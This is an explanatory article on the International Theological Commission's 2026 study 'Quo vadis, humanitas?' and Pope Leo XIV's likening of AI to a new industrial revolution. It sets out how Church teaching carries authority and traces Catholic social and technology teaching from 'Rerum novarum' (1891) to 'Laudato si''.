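# "Quo vadis, humanitas?" and Pope Leo XIV's comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution

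## The document, the pope and how Church teaching works

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* is a theological study of what a human being is, written at a time when some people expect technology to remake or replace the species. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Holy See (the central government of the Catholic Church), published it in Italian and Spanish on 4 March 2026, and an English translation followed. The Latin title means "Where are you going, humanity?" and adapts the question Saint Peter asks in an early Christian legend when he meets Christ on the road while fleeing Rome. The Pillar's *‘Quo vadis, humanitas?’* (2026), a guide from a Catholic news site, gives the study's length as around 28,000 words, or two hours' reading, and describes its likely readers as theologians, philosophers and laypeople who have already studied some theology.

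The question in the title comes up in no. 21 (Church documents are cited by paragraph number), where the Commission remarks that many people feel the future of humanity is at risk and asks where we are going. It had already narrowed this in no. 19 to a question about identity, asking what makes someone human and whether any of it is worth keeping as it is. It considers two rival answers. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death (no. 14). Posthumanists, in the Commission's strict sense of the word, deny that any fixed human form deserves special preservation and regard the line between human and machine as fluid (no. 15). The Commission proposes instead that every human life is a vocation, a call from God that awaits a free response (no. 18).

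AI is only one of the technologies the document discusses, but it comes up early. In no. 4, the Commission quotes Leo XIV's explanation that he chose the name Leo because the Church now faces "another industrial revolution" and new developments in AI. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in 1891 with *Rerum novarum*, a letter on the condition of workers.

### Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV was born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago in 1955. He earned a mathematics degree from Villanova University in 1977 and entered the Order of Saint Augustine, a Catholic religious order, that year. According to the Vatican's *Biography of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, he first went to Peru as a missionary in 1985. From 1988 he spent about a decade in the northern city of Trujillo, where he trained future Augustinians, taught canon law (the Church's legal system) and ran a parish. He then led the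 whole order from Rome for twelve years. Pope Francis sent him back to Peru in 2014 to head the diocese of Chiclayo, and he became a Peruvian citizen the following year. In 2023 Francis called him to Rome to run the department that helps the pope choose bishops, and made him a cardinal.

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. He is the first pope from the United States and the first Augustinian pope. Since October 2023 he had been a member of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department to which the Commission belongs, so he knew the department before he received its theologians' study. The Irish Times' *Pope begins 12-day trip to Latin America weeks after lung cancer surgery* (2026) reported that he set out for Uruguay, Argentina and Peru in November 2026.

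### Who speaks for the Church

Catholics believe that Christ gave the apostles the duty to teach and that this duty passed to the bishops, with the pope at their head. This official teaching authority is called the magisterium, a word also used for the body of teaching that popes and bishops have produced. In the preamble to *Tredecim Anni*, the 1982 letter that gave the Commission its present statutes, John Paul II distinguished the pope and the bishops, who hold the teaching office, from theologians, who help them carry it out.

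Not all of this teaching has the same force. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, credited the Commission with acknowledging this in one of its earlier texts. Doctrines that a pope or a council of bishops defines as infallible have the most force, but such definitions are very rare. Pius XII was the last pope to make one, in 1950, on a point about the Virgin Mary, and no pope has attempted one on technology.

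Below that level there is no official ranking. The nearest thing to a rule comes from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met in Rome from 1962 to 1965. In no. 25 of *Lumen gentium*, the Council's constitution on the Church, the bishops asked Catholics to give even the pope's non-infallible teaching a "religious submission of mind and will". They said that the kind of document a pope chooses, how often he repeats a doctrine and how he words it show how firmly he means it.

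An encyclical is a formal teaching letter issued under the pope's own name, usually after long preparation, and is among the weightiest forms of ordinary papal teaching. A speech or message is also papal teaching but carries less weight. Leo XIV's phrase about another industrial revolution comes from an address to the cardinals two days after his election. The phrase alone would hardly oblige a Catholic to hold a particular view of economic history. An idea that begins in a speech gains weight when the pope repeats it, and more when he puts it in an encyclical.

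Vatican departments, called dicasteries, also issue documents. According to no. 18 of *Donum veritatis*, the doctrinal department's 1990 instruction on the role of theologians, that department's documents share in the pope's ordinary magisterium when he has expressly approved them. Francis gave this approval to *Antiqua et nova*, the long note on AI that the department issued with the Dicastery for Culture and Education in January 2025. The note therefore ranks below an encyclical but above anything theologians write on their own.

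*Donum veritatis* also distinguishes firm principles from the "contingent and conjectural elements" that can be mixed with them, which matters for statements about technology. It concedes in no. 24 that Church authorities' pronouncements on such mixed questions have not always been free of deficiencies. "Workers deserve a living wage" is a principle, while "AI will put many of them out of work" is a forecast, and a pope has no special knowledge of the labour market. A document's rank determines how much deference Catholics owe to its moral teaching, but its factual claims have to be judged on the evidence, as any other author's would be.

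### The Commission and the pope's approval

Paul VI set up the International Theological Commission in 1969, two years after a synod (a consultative meeting of bishops) requested it. The Spanish theologian Juan Luis Lorda, in *The International Theological Commission at the service of commission and dialogue* (2023), traces the idea to complaints during the Council about the Vatican's doctrinal office, which had investigated theologians in secret and favoured one school of thought. A standing panel from many schools and countries was meant to broaden the office's outlook. Its first members included Karl Rahner, Henri de Lubac and Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI. Lorda thinks some of the early hopes were unrealistic, since scholars who live elsewhere and meet once a year cannot help much with an office's daily business. He thinks the Commission's real use is slow work on large themes.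 The Pillar calls it a theological early warning system, citing its 2018 text on synodality (shared deliberation in the Church), which came out before most Catholics had heard the word and was still a reference point after a two-session synod on the subject.

Under John Paul II's statutes, the Commission's duty is to study doctrinal problems of great importance, especially new ones, and so to "offer its help to the Magisterium" (article 1). The pope appoints its members, normally no more than thirty, for renewable five-year terms, from names proposed by the cardinal who heads the doctrinal department after he has heard the bishops' conferences (article 4). The same cardinal presides over the Commission. These rules give the members no share in the bishops' teaching office, and the Commission itself made this point in a set of theses in 1975. As the Polish theologian Marek Jagodziński summarises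 them in *Ecumenical Impulses in the Documents of the International Theological Commission* (2023), bishops have their authority from ordination, while theologians have theirs from scholarly competence, exercised within the faith and with the Church's commission to teach.

The pope nevertheless approved *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, though it is easy to overstate what his approval means. According to the Commission's preliminary note, its members approved the text unanimously at their 2025 plenary session and submitted it to their president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández. Fernández obtained Leo XIV's approval and authorised publication on 9 February 2026.

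The note records that the members approved the text *in forma specifica*. Canon lawyers normally use that phrase when a pope adopts another body's decision as his own, so it could mislead a reader who knows some canon law. Here it refers to the theologians' own vote, which commits the Commission to the text. Under Article 12 of the statutes, a text that the members approve only in general terms may appear as the personal work of its authors, but it does not commit the Commission.

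The same article sets a modest condition for publication. A document with majority support may be published provided there is "not any difficulty on the part of the Apostolic See", that is, of the pope and his offices. The preliminary note sounds more favourable, since it reports approval and not just the absence of an objection. But the approval led to an authorisation to publish, and Leo XIV does not adopt the contents as his own teaching anywhere in the note. It seems fair to infer that he and his doctrinal chief found nothing in the text that ought to prevent publication. A Catholic who thinks the Commission has misdescribed posthumanism is disagreeing with a panel of respected theologians, which is a reason for care but falls well short of defying the pope.

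Some would give such texts more authority. *A non-magisterial magisterial statement?*, a Catholic World Report commentary on a document from a different Vatican commission under Cardinal Kurt Koch, argues that a prelate who issues a theological text as head of a pontifical body performs a small but definite act of magisterium, whatever disclaimers come with it. Fernández, also a prelate, released *Quo vadis, humanitas?* as the Commission's president. The parallel is imperfect, because the Commission's statutes explicitly distinguish between those who teach with authority and those who assist them.

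News reports tend to blur these distinctions. The Star's *Vatican warns AI could lead to 'social control'* (2026), an agency story on the study, attributes the warning to "the Vatican" in its headline and first sentence and names the Commission only afterwards. A hurried reader would assume that the pope had spoken. He did so two months later in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which quotes the Commission's study. The quoted passages now share the encyclical's authority, but the standing of the rest of the study is unchanged.

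Most of the theologians who voted for the study have now left. Leo XIV named 24 new members to the Commission on 19 October 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Rinunce e nomine* (2026). Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV increases lay appointments to International Theology Commission* (2026) counted six returning members, and eight women among the thirty, up from five. It also relayed a complaint that some members publicly hold views at odds with Church teaching, for instance on the ordination of women. If that is right, it is one more reason not to treat a seat on the Commission as papal endorsement of a theologian's opinions. Leo XIV has asked the new group to work on tradition and on how the faith takes root in different cultures, so another study on AI looks unlikely before 2031.

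### Social doctrine, Christian anthropology and dignity

Social doctrine is Catholic teaching on the economy, work, politics and society, which the Church has organised as a body since *Rerum novarum*. In no. 45 of that encyclical, for example, Leo XIII held that a just wage must be enough to support a thrifty worker, and that an employer who pays less commits an injustice even if the worker agreed to the terms for fear of something worse. Non-Catholics can follow that argument too, and popes since the 1960s have often addressed their social encyclicals to all people of good will.

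Christian anthropology, as The Pillar defines it, is the study of human beings in relation to God, and it has little to do with the social science of the same name. The International Theological Commission adds that it understands human beings as made for relationship and as answering a call, and therefore as responsible (no. 10). Faced with the proposal to copy a person's mind onto a computer before the body dies, a secular philosopher might ask whether the copy would have the right memories. A theologian would start from the Council's description of the human being, which the Commission quotes in no. 7, as "whole and entire, body and soul, heart and conscience, mind and will", and would object that even a perfect copy of the mind leaves out part of the person. The Commission has worked in this field for decades, and its list of its own documents includes texts on anthropology from 1981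 and 2004 and one on human dignity and rights from 1983.

In Catholic use, dignity is the worth that every human being has simply by being human, whereas in everyday English it is often something a person can lose through illness or disgrace. The Commission calls this dignity infinite, and describes being a person who has it as a free gift that comes before anything we do, not something "we have constructed or acquired" (no. 2). When Francis revised the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, in 2018 to rule out the death penalty, the reason given in no. 2267 was that even very serious crimes do not take away a person's dignity. On this account, a machine that outperformed people at every task would not reduce their dignity, because dignity does not depend on performance.

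### The main texts by date

- **15 May 1891:** *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour.
- **7 December 1965:** *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church in the modern world. Its sixtieth anniversary prompted the Commission's study.
- **24 May 2015:** *Laudato si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment, with his critique of the "technocratic paradigm", his name for letting efficiency, control and profit decide everything.
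- **28 February 2020:** the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a declaration that the Pontifical Academy for Life signed with Microsoft, IBM and others. It is a joint pledge and not an act of the magisterium. Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, which has passages on digital life, followed on 3 October.
- **28 January 2025:** *Antiqua et nova*, the note on AI and human intelligence from two Vatican dicasteries.
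- **10 May 2025:** Leo XIV's address to the cardinals, in which he explains his name.
- **4 March 2026:** *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, the Commission's study.
- **25 May 2026:** *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) led its report with his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel.

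## "Rerum novarum" and Church teaching on labour, 1891 to 1991

Factory workers in Europe had little protection when Leo XIII became pope in 1878. Children worked in mills and mines, employers could dismiss anyone who complained, and France did not legalise trade unions until 1884. In *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII traced the workers' weakness to the abolition of the guilds, the old associations of craftsmen, a century earlier. Nothing had replaced them, so workers faced their employers "isolated and helpless" (no. 3). Socialists proposed common ownership as the remedy and were winning over Catholic workers.

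The Church had lost power too. Italian troops took Rome in 1870 and ended what remained of the pope's own state, and in Germany the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, spent much of the 1870s on a legal campaign against the Church, the Kulturkampf. Schasching (1993), in *100 Jahre Rerum novarum*, an essay that draws on the encyclical's drafts in the Vatican archive, writes that the Church had a privileged place in a society of farmers and craftsmen, and that many Catholics feared an industrial society would push it to the margins. Schasching notes that farming and crafts were still by far the largest parts of the economy in Italy and several other countries at the end of the century.

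### The groups behind the text

Many of the Catholics who first took up the workers' cause were conservative noblemen. According to *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012), an article in the journal *New Blackfriars*, a group of them formed a committee in Geneva after the fall of Rome and became known as the Black International, a name that imitated the socialist International. Most were monarchists from France and Austria. They wanted to restore the pope's political power and decided that the Church could regain its standing only with the support of the poor. After the Vienna stock exchange collapsed in 1873, they called for Sunday rest, housing for the poor and better working conditions for women and children.

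Some of them later joined the Fribourg Union, a study circle that met in Switzerland in the 1880s. Its members' favourite idea came from Emmanuel von Ketteler, bishop of Mainz, who wanted to revive what he took to be the cooperative society of the Middle Ages. The Austrian baron Karl von Vogelsang developed this into corporatism, a plan to organise each trade as one body of employers and workers. Léon Harmel, the only major industrialist in these debates, brought pilgrimages of workers to Rome. In 1887 Leo XIII told one group of these pilgrims that the state ought to intervene when work threatened morality, justice, human dignity or the worker's home life. Catholic congresses at Liège favoured state regulation of working conditions, while one at Angers in 1890 opposed it.

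Schasching also found more eccentric advice to Leo XIII among the papers. Some correspondents wanted him to bring back the ban on lending at interest, arguing that people who earned nothing on their savings would stop accumulating capital. Others proposed Christian factories with nuns in the office, common prayers and a chapel on site. Such experiments in Bohemia, the Black Forest and Switzerland soon failed. Leo adopted neither proposal. In May 1890 he asked the Jesuit Matteo Liberatore for a draft, and by September he had a second from Cardinal Tommaso Zigliara, a Dominican. Liberatore and Cardinal Camillo Mazzella then wrote most of a third, and corrections continued even after the printers had set the text.

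### The argument of "Rerum novarum"

The title comes from the encyclical's opening words, which mean "of new things". In Latin, *res novae* usually means political upheaval, and the official English version uses the phrase "the spirit of revolutionary change" (no. 1). Leo XIII wrote that this spirit had spread from politics into economic life.

Leo XIII first argued that the socialists' remedy would hurt workers before anyone else (no. 4). A man takes a job to have something of his own. If he saves part of his wages and buys a plot of land, the land is his wages in another form, so a state that takes the land takes his pay (no. 5). More generally, Leo argued that animals live by instinct and need things only for immediate use, but people can reason about the future and so need lasting possessions, including land that will go on feeding them (nos. 6–7). When a farmer clears wild ground, his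 work becomes inseparable from the soil, and it would be unjust for someone else to enjoy the result (nos. 9–10). A father also needs property to pass on to his children (no. 13).

Nearly all of these examples concern land. They apply better to a small farmer than to someone who owns shares in a steelworks, and they offer little to a factory worker with no savings. Leo XIII's response was that the law should help as many people as possible to become owners (no. 46).

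He also put limits on ownership. He wrote that God gave the earth to mankind in general (no. 8) and that owners should share what they have when others are in need, though except in extreme cases this is a duty of charity that human law does not enforce (no. 22). *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* recounts that Liberatore's draft had gone further, following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in treating the world's goods as originally common and private property as secondary. Zigliara made private property an absolute right. Nobody has explained the change, but it may have been meant to distance the Church from Henry George, an American economist whose proposal for a single tax on land had won over a New York priest. "Absolute" is a little too strong for the published text, because Leo let the state control the use of property for the public good (no. 47). But he also called the inviolability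 of private property the first principle of any attempt to help the poor (no. 15).

After discussing property, Leo XIII turned to the duties of each class. He thought that inequality was natural (no. 17) and that class war was a mistake, since "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital" (no. 19). He wrote that workers must do the work they agreed to do, leave the employer's property alone and avoid violence, and that employers must respect each worker's dignity, allow time for religion, demand no more work than a person's strength, age and sex permit, and pay a just wage (no. 20).

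The most contested point was what counts as just pay. Economic liberals, who wanted the state to leave markets alone, held that a wage was fair if both sides had freely agreed to it (no. 43). Leo XIII replied that work is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a man's strength is his own, and if work were only personal, he could accept any wage or none. But it is also necessary, because a poor man can stay alive only by working (no. 44). Since he has a duty to preserve his life, he has a right to earn what that requires. Leo therefore held that a wage too low to live on is unjust even when the worker has agreed to it (no. 45).

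This argument sets a minimum wage that supports one person, but it does not settle whether the wage must also support a family. Liberatore wanted a wage that would support a household. Zigliara chose the lower standard, which stayed in the final text. Leo XIII added that a worker who could comfortably support a wife and children would find it easy to save (no. 46), but he did not make such a wage a requirement of justice.

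Leo XIII gave the state a limited role. Public authority must step in when a class suffers or faces harm that nothing else can prevent, but only as far as the remedy requires (no. 36). The poor have first claim on its protection because the rich can look after themselves (no. 37). Leo wanted working hours that people's strength could bear, shorter hours for miners, and no factory work for children until their bodies and minds had developed (no. 42). He also wanted the law to restrain agitators (no. 38) and to prevent strikes by removing their causes (no. 39).

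The last part of the argument is that people have a natural right to form associations, and that a state that forbids them contradicts the principle of its own existence (no. 51). Workers' unions are the most important kind, and they may consist "either of workmen alone, or of workmen and employers together" (no. 49). Schasching found that Leo XIII had this phrase added when the encyclical was already in print with the date of 10 May, so that nobody could doubt the right of workers to organise by themselves. Leo's own ideal was still the mixed association that the corporatists favoured.

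*The Myth of Rerum Novarum* argues that Leo XIII commended religious confraternities, not labour unions. He did say that associations must pay chief attention to religion and morality (no. 57). But he also expected them to go well beyond devotion by dealing with hours and factory hygiene (no. 45), settling disputes, finding members steady work and keeping a fund for accidents, sickness and old age (no. 58).

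*Rerum novarum* contains little about technology, although it is closely linked with the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIII mentioned the growth of industry and the "marvellous discoveries of science" in his first paragraph but did not return to them. The official English version contains no reference to machines, and Leo did not discuss whether they destroy jobs or make work duller. He complained about owners who pay too little and demand too much, and his remedies would apply equally well to work done with hand tools.

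### Effects and criticism

*Rerum novarum* affected Catholic activists at once. *Vers le peuple*, a French-language work on the Catholic social movement, reports that Count Blome told the Fribourg Union at its last meeting, a few months later, that any history of the movement would now need two chapters, one before the encyclical and one after. Some readers interpreted it more radically than Leo XIII liked, and he had to write to the German bishops to warn them against this. Catholic World Report's *Is Rerum Novarum a Socialist Manifesto?* argues that the attack on socialism surprised nobody in 1891, but that people were surprised to see a pope teach on matters many considered none of religion's business, when earlier popes had mostly condemned errors.

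The fullest list of *Rerum novarum*'s results is in *Quadragesimo anno*, the encyclical Pius XI issued for its fortieth anniversary in 1931. He credited *Rerum novarum* with Catholic study groups and university courses (no. 20), priests who promoted social legislation in parliaments (no. 27) and Christian unions with a vast membership (no. 36). He also thought the labour principles that statesmen adopted after the First World War matched Leo XIII's so closely that they seemed to come from him (no. 22). Pius XI was not a neutral witness, and he wrote that people who thought little of the encyclical were blasphemous, ignorant or unjust (no. 39). His concessions are more useful as evidence. He acknowledged that some governments had already acted before 1891 (no. 26) and that socialist and communist unions still had more members than Catholic ones (no. 36).

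The most common criticism of Leo XIII is that he came late. Marx and Engels had published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848. Britain had restricted child labour in factories in 1833, and Bismarck, an opponent of the Church, had introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s. Schasching accepts that Leo was not the first to call for state intervention, but replies that the call mattered because it came from the Church at a time when many Catholics distrusted governments with good reason, and that it settled the argument among Catholics about such intervention. He also admits that too few priests and lay Catholics knew or cared enough about economic life to make full use of the teaching.

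Credit for the unions is harder to assign. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* points out that unions existed in Britain long before 1891 and denies that the encyclical deserves any credit for Catholic unions. It argues that these arose because the Church forbade Catholics to join with non-Catholics, and that they may have harmed workers by splitting the labour movement. This is a strong objection to the claim that the encyclical started trade unionism. It is a weaker argument that the encyclical had no influence, because Leo XIII told Christian workers to form their own associations where the existing ones endangered their faith (no. 54). He therefore bears some responsibility for separate Catholic unions, whether they helped or harmed workers.

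The link between "Rerum novarum" and political parties is looser still. Germany's largely Catholic Centre Party was already twenty years old when the encyclical appeared in 1891. In 1901 Leo XIII ruled that "Christian democracy" should mean charitable work among the people and have no political sense. The Christian Democratic parties that governed Italy and West Germany after 1945 drew on Catholic social teaching, but also on many other sources, including the experience of dictatorship and war.

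Critics also call the encyclical mainly anti-socialist. The case against socialism and for property comes first and takes up twelve of its 64 paragraphs, and fear of socialism was clearly one of Leo XIII's reasons for writing. But he also rejects the free-market theory of wages in nos. 43 to 45, which a purely anti-socialist letter would not have needed to do. The evidence suggests that Leo joined a campaign for labour protection that others had begun and made it respectable for Catholics who would otherwise have distrusted it, a more modest achievement than the popular title "the workers' charter" implies.

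### "Quadragesimo anno": concentrated power and subsidiarity

By 1931 the Depression had put millions out of work, and Pius XI thought capitalism had changed. Leo XIII had worried about owners, but Pius worried about a small group who often owned little and managed other people's invested money (no. 105). Because they controlled credit, he wrote, "no one can breathe against their will" (no. 106). He believed unlimited competition had produced this power by letting only the strongest survive (no. 107), and that those who held it then fought for control of the state (no. 108).

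He also settled some questions Leo had left open. He said a worker's pay must be enough to support a family (no. 71), though he tied this to the view that mothers should work mainly at home. Pay must also take account of what the business can afford (no. 72) and of the effect on employment, since wages that are too high or too low put people out of work (no. 74). He recommended giving workers some share in ownership, management or profits (no. 65). He rejected the charge that the Church sided with the rich, but said that Catholic employers who exploited their workers had made it look true (no. 125).

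The best-known passage of the encyclical is on subsidiarity. A community should not take from individuals what they can do by their own effort, and a larger body should not take over what smaller ones can manage (no. 79). Larger bodies exist to help smaller ones, and the Latin word *subsidium* means "help". A state freed from lesser tasks can do properly what only it can do (no. 80). Pius also wanted public authority to bring economic power under control (no. 110) and held that some kinds of property carry too much power to leave in private hands (no. 114), though people sometimes quote the principle of subsidiarity as an argument for weak government.

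Pius wanted to replace class conflict with self-governing bodies for each industry and profession (nos. 81–87), a version of the corporatism of the 1880s. His plan was uncomfortably similar to the system in Fascist Italy, which he described without naming the country. The government there licensed one union for each trade and banned strikes. Pius listed the system's advantages, including the repression of socialist organisations, and then reported the fear of "some" that the state was taking the place of free activity (no. 95). He could have used his own principle of subsidiarity to make that objection more firmly. He was much blunter about socialism, even in its moderate form, and wrote that nobody could be both a good Catholic and a true socialist (no. 120).

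### "Laborem exercens": automation and the priority of labour

John Paul II compared coming changes to the Industrial Revolution 44 years before Leo XIV spoke of another one. In *Laborem exercens* (1981), he wrote that many experts expected these changes to affect work "no less than the industrial revolution of the last century" (no. 1). He cited automation, more expensive energy and raw materials, pollution, and the demands of formerly colonised peoples. He thought millions of skilled workers might lose their jobs, at least for a time, but added that it was not the Church's task to analyse such consequences scientifically.

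Machines, almost absent from "Rerum novarum", now had a substantial place in the argument. John Paul II called technology the worker's ally because it makes work easier and faster and often improves what people produce. But it can become "almost his enemy" (no. 5) when mechanisation takes away the satisfaction, creativity and responsibility in a job, when it takes away the job itself, or when it makes the worker a slave of the machine. By this standard, technology could be almost an enemy even in a factory that kept its whole staff, if it left them nothing to do except follow a machine's pace.

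This rests on a distinction between two senses of work. In the objective sense, work is what people do and the tools they use, from ploughs to microprocessors (no. 5). In the subjective sense, it is the act of a person, who develops as a human being by working (nos. 6 and 9). John Paul II ranked the subjective sense above the objective, so that the value of a job depends primarily on the fact that a person does it. He wrote that the human being remains the proper "subject" of work, the one whose action it is, even when the machine seems to do the work and the human merely supervises (no. 5).

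The same ranking supports John Paul II's principle that labour has priority over capital (no. 12). Capital here means all the means of production, including computers. People made all of these, so capital is the product of earlier labour, and it remains an instrument, whereas the worker is a person. Whether this history supports the moral conclusion is open to question. Building a robot might give its engineers a claim on it, but it is less obvious why their work should give one to the welder it replaces. John Paul II's fuller answer relies on the universal destination of goods, the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone. He argues that owners hold the means of production legitimately only if these serve labour (no. 14), and that each generation works at a "great workbench" inherited from all the earlier ones.

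He therefore supported worker shareholding and profit-sharing and accepted public ownership of some industries under suitable conditions. But he warned that nationalisation alone hands control to another small group, the officials (no. 14). The warning was pointed coming from a Polish pope, because the independent union Solidarity was then challenging Poland's communist government. He also went further than Leo XIII on unions, calling them indispensable in modern industrial societies and defending the right to strike without punishment, though only as a last resort (no. 20).

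John Paul II extended responsibility for unemployment beyond the direct employer. He used the term "indirect employer" for the states, institutions and rules that shape what any one employer can offer (no. 17). The indirect employer has a duty to act against unemployment, and the unemployed have a claim to support that follows from the common right to the world's goods (no. 18). John Paul II wrote that educated workers can also become a proletariat when more people gain degrees while demand for their labour falls (no. 8).

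### "Centesimus annus": knowledge as property

Communist governments had fallen across central and eastern Europe by the time John Paul II marked the centenary of *Rerum novarum* with a new encyclical in May 1991. According to EBSCO's *Centesimus Annus by John Paul II*, he blamed communism's failure on its neglect of the spiritual side of human life and favoured a capitalism that recognises social responsibility and human dignity. He said Leo XIII's letter had given the Church a kind of citizenship in modern public life, an image Schasching uses in his own assessment.

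The most important addition for later debates about technology is in no. 32. Leo XIII had defended property with the example of a worker who buys land. John Paul II observed that owning know-how, technology and skill was becoming just as important as owning land, and that the wealth of industrial nations now depended on it more than on natural resources. In no. 33 he wrote that many people, perhaps most, had no way to acquire the knowledge needed to take part in such an economy. He thought they could end up on its margins even where nobody was directly exploiting them.

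## Church teaching on technology and digital media, 1963 to 2019

The labour encyclicals dealt with technology mainly through its effects on workers. From the 1960s, bishops and popes also asked whether technical progress makes people more human, including patients and television viewers as well as workers. They used "more human" to mean growing in the qualities they valued most in a person, such as wisdom, responsibility and concern for others. They thought this growth could stall even as machines improved.

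### Progress and the whole person

This line of teaching starts with the Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et spes* (1965). The bishops began by approving of human achievements, which they called "a sign of God's grace" and no threat to his power, because God had charged human beings with governing the earth (no. 34). They also defended the independence of science and deplored the failure of some Christians to respect it, citing a biography of Galileo in a footnote (no. 36).

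The bishops' main claim about technology is that technical advances can supply the material for human progress but cannot bring it about by themselves (no. 35). They reasoned that people who work change themselves as well as the things around them, and that this change in themselves is worth more, because a person is "more precious for what he is than for what he has". On this view, a new drug or a faster train is material for progress, but greater justice and brotherhood matter more. The bishops also thought that a longer life could not satisfy the human desire for a higher one (no. 18). But they admitted that the Church does not always have a solution to particular problems (no. 33).

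In *Populorum progressio*, Paul VI (1967) applied the idea to poor countries. He argued that economic growth alone was not enough, because authentic development must "foster the development of each man and of the whole man" (no. 14). Growth therefore falls short if it leaves the poor behind or brings wealth without education, culture or a spiritual life. This principle is called integral development, and *Integral Human Development*, a page from the Vatican department responsible for the subject, still uses Paul VI's definition.

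His reason was that God calls every human life to some task and gives each person abilities to cultivate (no. 15). Hunger can stop people from doing this, and so can selfishness. Paul VI listed both among "less than human conditions" (no. 21), so even a rich country could be underdeveloped. He also warned that technocracy, the reign of technology, might do as much harm in future as unrestrained markets had done (no. 34). He wrote that people are truly human only if they are masters of their own actions. A system that raised everyone's income but made all their decisions for them would seem to fail his test.

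John Paul II took a darker view in his first encyclical, *Redemptor hominis* (1979). He wrote that people had come to fear the products of their own genius, some of which could destroy them. He asked whether progress makes life on earth "more human" in every respect (no. 15, Vatican English translation). He had no doubt that it did in some respects, but he was less sure that people were becoming more responsible or readier to help the weakest, because he thought moral development was lagging behind technology. He concluded that ethics must have priority over technology, and persons over things (no. 16). In a newspaper column also titled *Redemptor Hominis*, Weigel (2026) calls the letter the first encyclical devoted to the Christian idea of the human person.

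The claim that morals lag behind machines is common but very hard to test. John Paul II partly acknowledged this later, writing that it is not easy to compare centuries morally because historical standards change (no. 17). His question can still be useful without the claim. A hospital can ask whether a new system leaves its nurses more attentive to patients without first deciding whether humanity has improved morally since 1900.

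### Self-creation and the technocratic paradigm

In *Caritas in veritate* (2009), Benedict XVI was more concerned with biotechnology and the idea that people could make themselves. He argued that each of us builds an "I" on a "self" that we have received (no. 68), so a person who claims sole responsibility for what he becomes misunderstands his own situation. He thought humanity makes the same mistake if it expects to "re-create itself through the 'wonders' of technology". Writing during a financial crisis, he compared this with an economy that relies on the "wonders" of finance.

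He thought the mistake came from asking "how" too often and "why" too rarely, until people treat whatever is possible and efficient as true (no. 70). With IVF, embryo research and cloning in mind, he wrote that the social question had become "a radically anthropological question" (no. 75), one about what a human being is.

A non-believer can accept the first half of this argument, since nobody chooses their parents or their genes. But it doesn't follow that we should leave what we have received unchanged. We correct short sight, for example, and Benedict also accepted some changes, since he welcomed technology that overcomes material limits. To separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, he relied on moral norms that he believed God has written on the human heart (no. 68), which required his readers to share more of his beliefs.

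In *Laudato si'*, Francis (2015) gave the problem its best-known name, the technocratic paradigm. In this way of looking at the world, a person uses rational procedures to gain control over an object, as if it were formless and "completely open to manipulation" (no. 106). Francis wrote that people have always altered nature, but for a long time they worked with what it allowed, and now they try to extract everything they can. He objected that they have extended a method from science and technology to the whole of life (no. 107).

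Francis also returned to the Church's tradition of teaching on labour. He objected to an economy that cuts costs by replacing workers with machines, and he wrote that progress should not aim to replace more and more human work (no. 128). He thought cash support for the poor should be provisional, and that the larger aim should be to let them live with dignity through work.

Much of Francis's diagnosis comes from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), a German priest and theologian born in Verona. Francis began a doctoral thesis on Guardini in 1986 but never finished it. In *Laudato si'* he quotes *The End of the Modern World*, in which Guardini argued after the Second World War that modern people had acquired enormous power without learning to use it well. Gascoigne also stresses this debt in *Pope Francis' Critique of the 'Technocratic Paradigm'* and cites Francis's 2023 summary of the paradigm as,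 at bottom, the belief that more technical and economic power will "automatically" bring goodness and truth.

Francis's borrowing from Guardini left some questions unresolved. In no. 108 he quotes Guardini's view that technology advances for power, not for profit or human well-being, but in no. 109 he writes that the economy accepts every technical advance with a view to profit. Both motives may operate, but they call for different remedies. A tax or a liability rule can change what is profitable but may do little about a desire for power. Francis also calls it "inconceivable" today to employ technology as a mere instrument (no. 108), yet insists that we have the freedom to limit and direct it (no. 112). His examples of that freedom include cooperatives of small producers that pollute less, which seem a modest answer to a problem he describes as global.

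O'Neill (2024), in the theological article *Re-enchanting the World*, finds more coherence in the critique. He objects, among other things, that the paradigm reduces prudence, the skill of judging what to do in a particular case, to technique. For example, an engineer can calculate the cheapest way to build a dam, but deciding whether to flood a village for it requires prudence. O'Neill thinks this objection supports Francis's concern for the poor and for future generations.

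### Are the popes hostile to progress?

Popes have often praised technology, although the phrase "technocratic paradigm" alone might suggest that they dislike it. Paul VI called industrialisation necessary for economic growth and human progress (no. 25), and blamed the hardships that came with it on bad economic ideas, not on industry itself (no. 26). Benedict XVI thought it as wrong to dream of a return to nature as to idealise technical progress (no. 14). He described technology as "a profoundly human reality" that reduces risks, saves labour and improves living conditions (no. 69).

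Francis was grateful for advances in medicine, engineering and communications (no. 102) and asked who could deny the beauty of an aircraft or a skyscraper (no. 103). "Nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age," he wrote (no. 114). He conceded that there was no conclusive proof that genetically modified crops harmed people and that they had brought economic growth to some regions (no. 134). But he worried that fewer owners were coming to control land and seed production.

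A narrower but stronger objection is that the popes offer principles for judging technology but say little about how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. In the same paragraph as the remark about the Stone Age, Francis asked the world to slow down, but he did not discuss how delay would harm a patient waiting for a treatment. He also complained of "drab apartment blocks" (no. 113), which can be a great improvement for a family from a slum.

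### Media as tools

The Church's teaching on media began separately and a little earlier. In its decree *Inter mirifica* (1963), the Second Vatican Council welcomed the press, cinema, radio and television as inventions that people had made with God's help (no. 1), and said the Church had a right to use them (no. 3).

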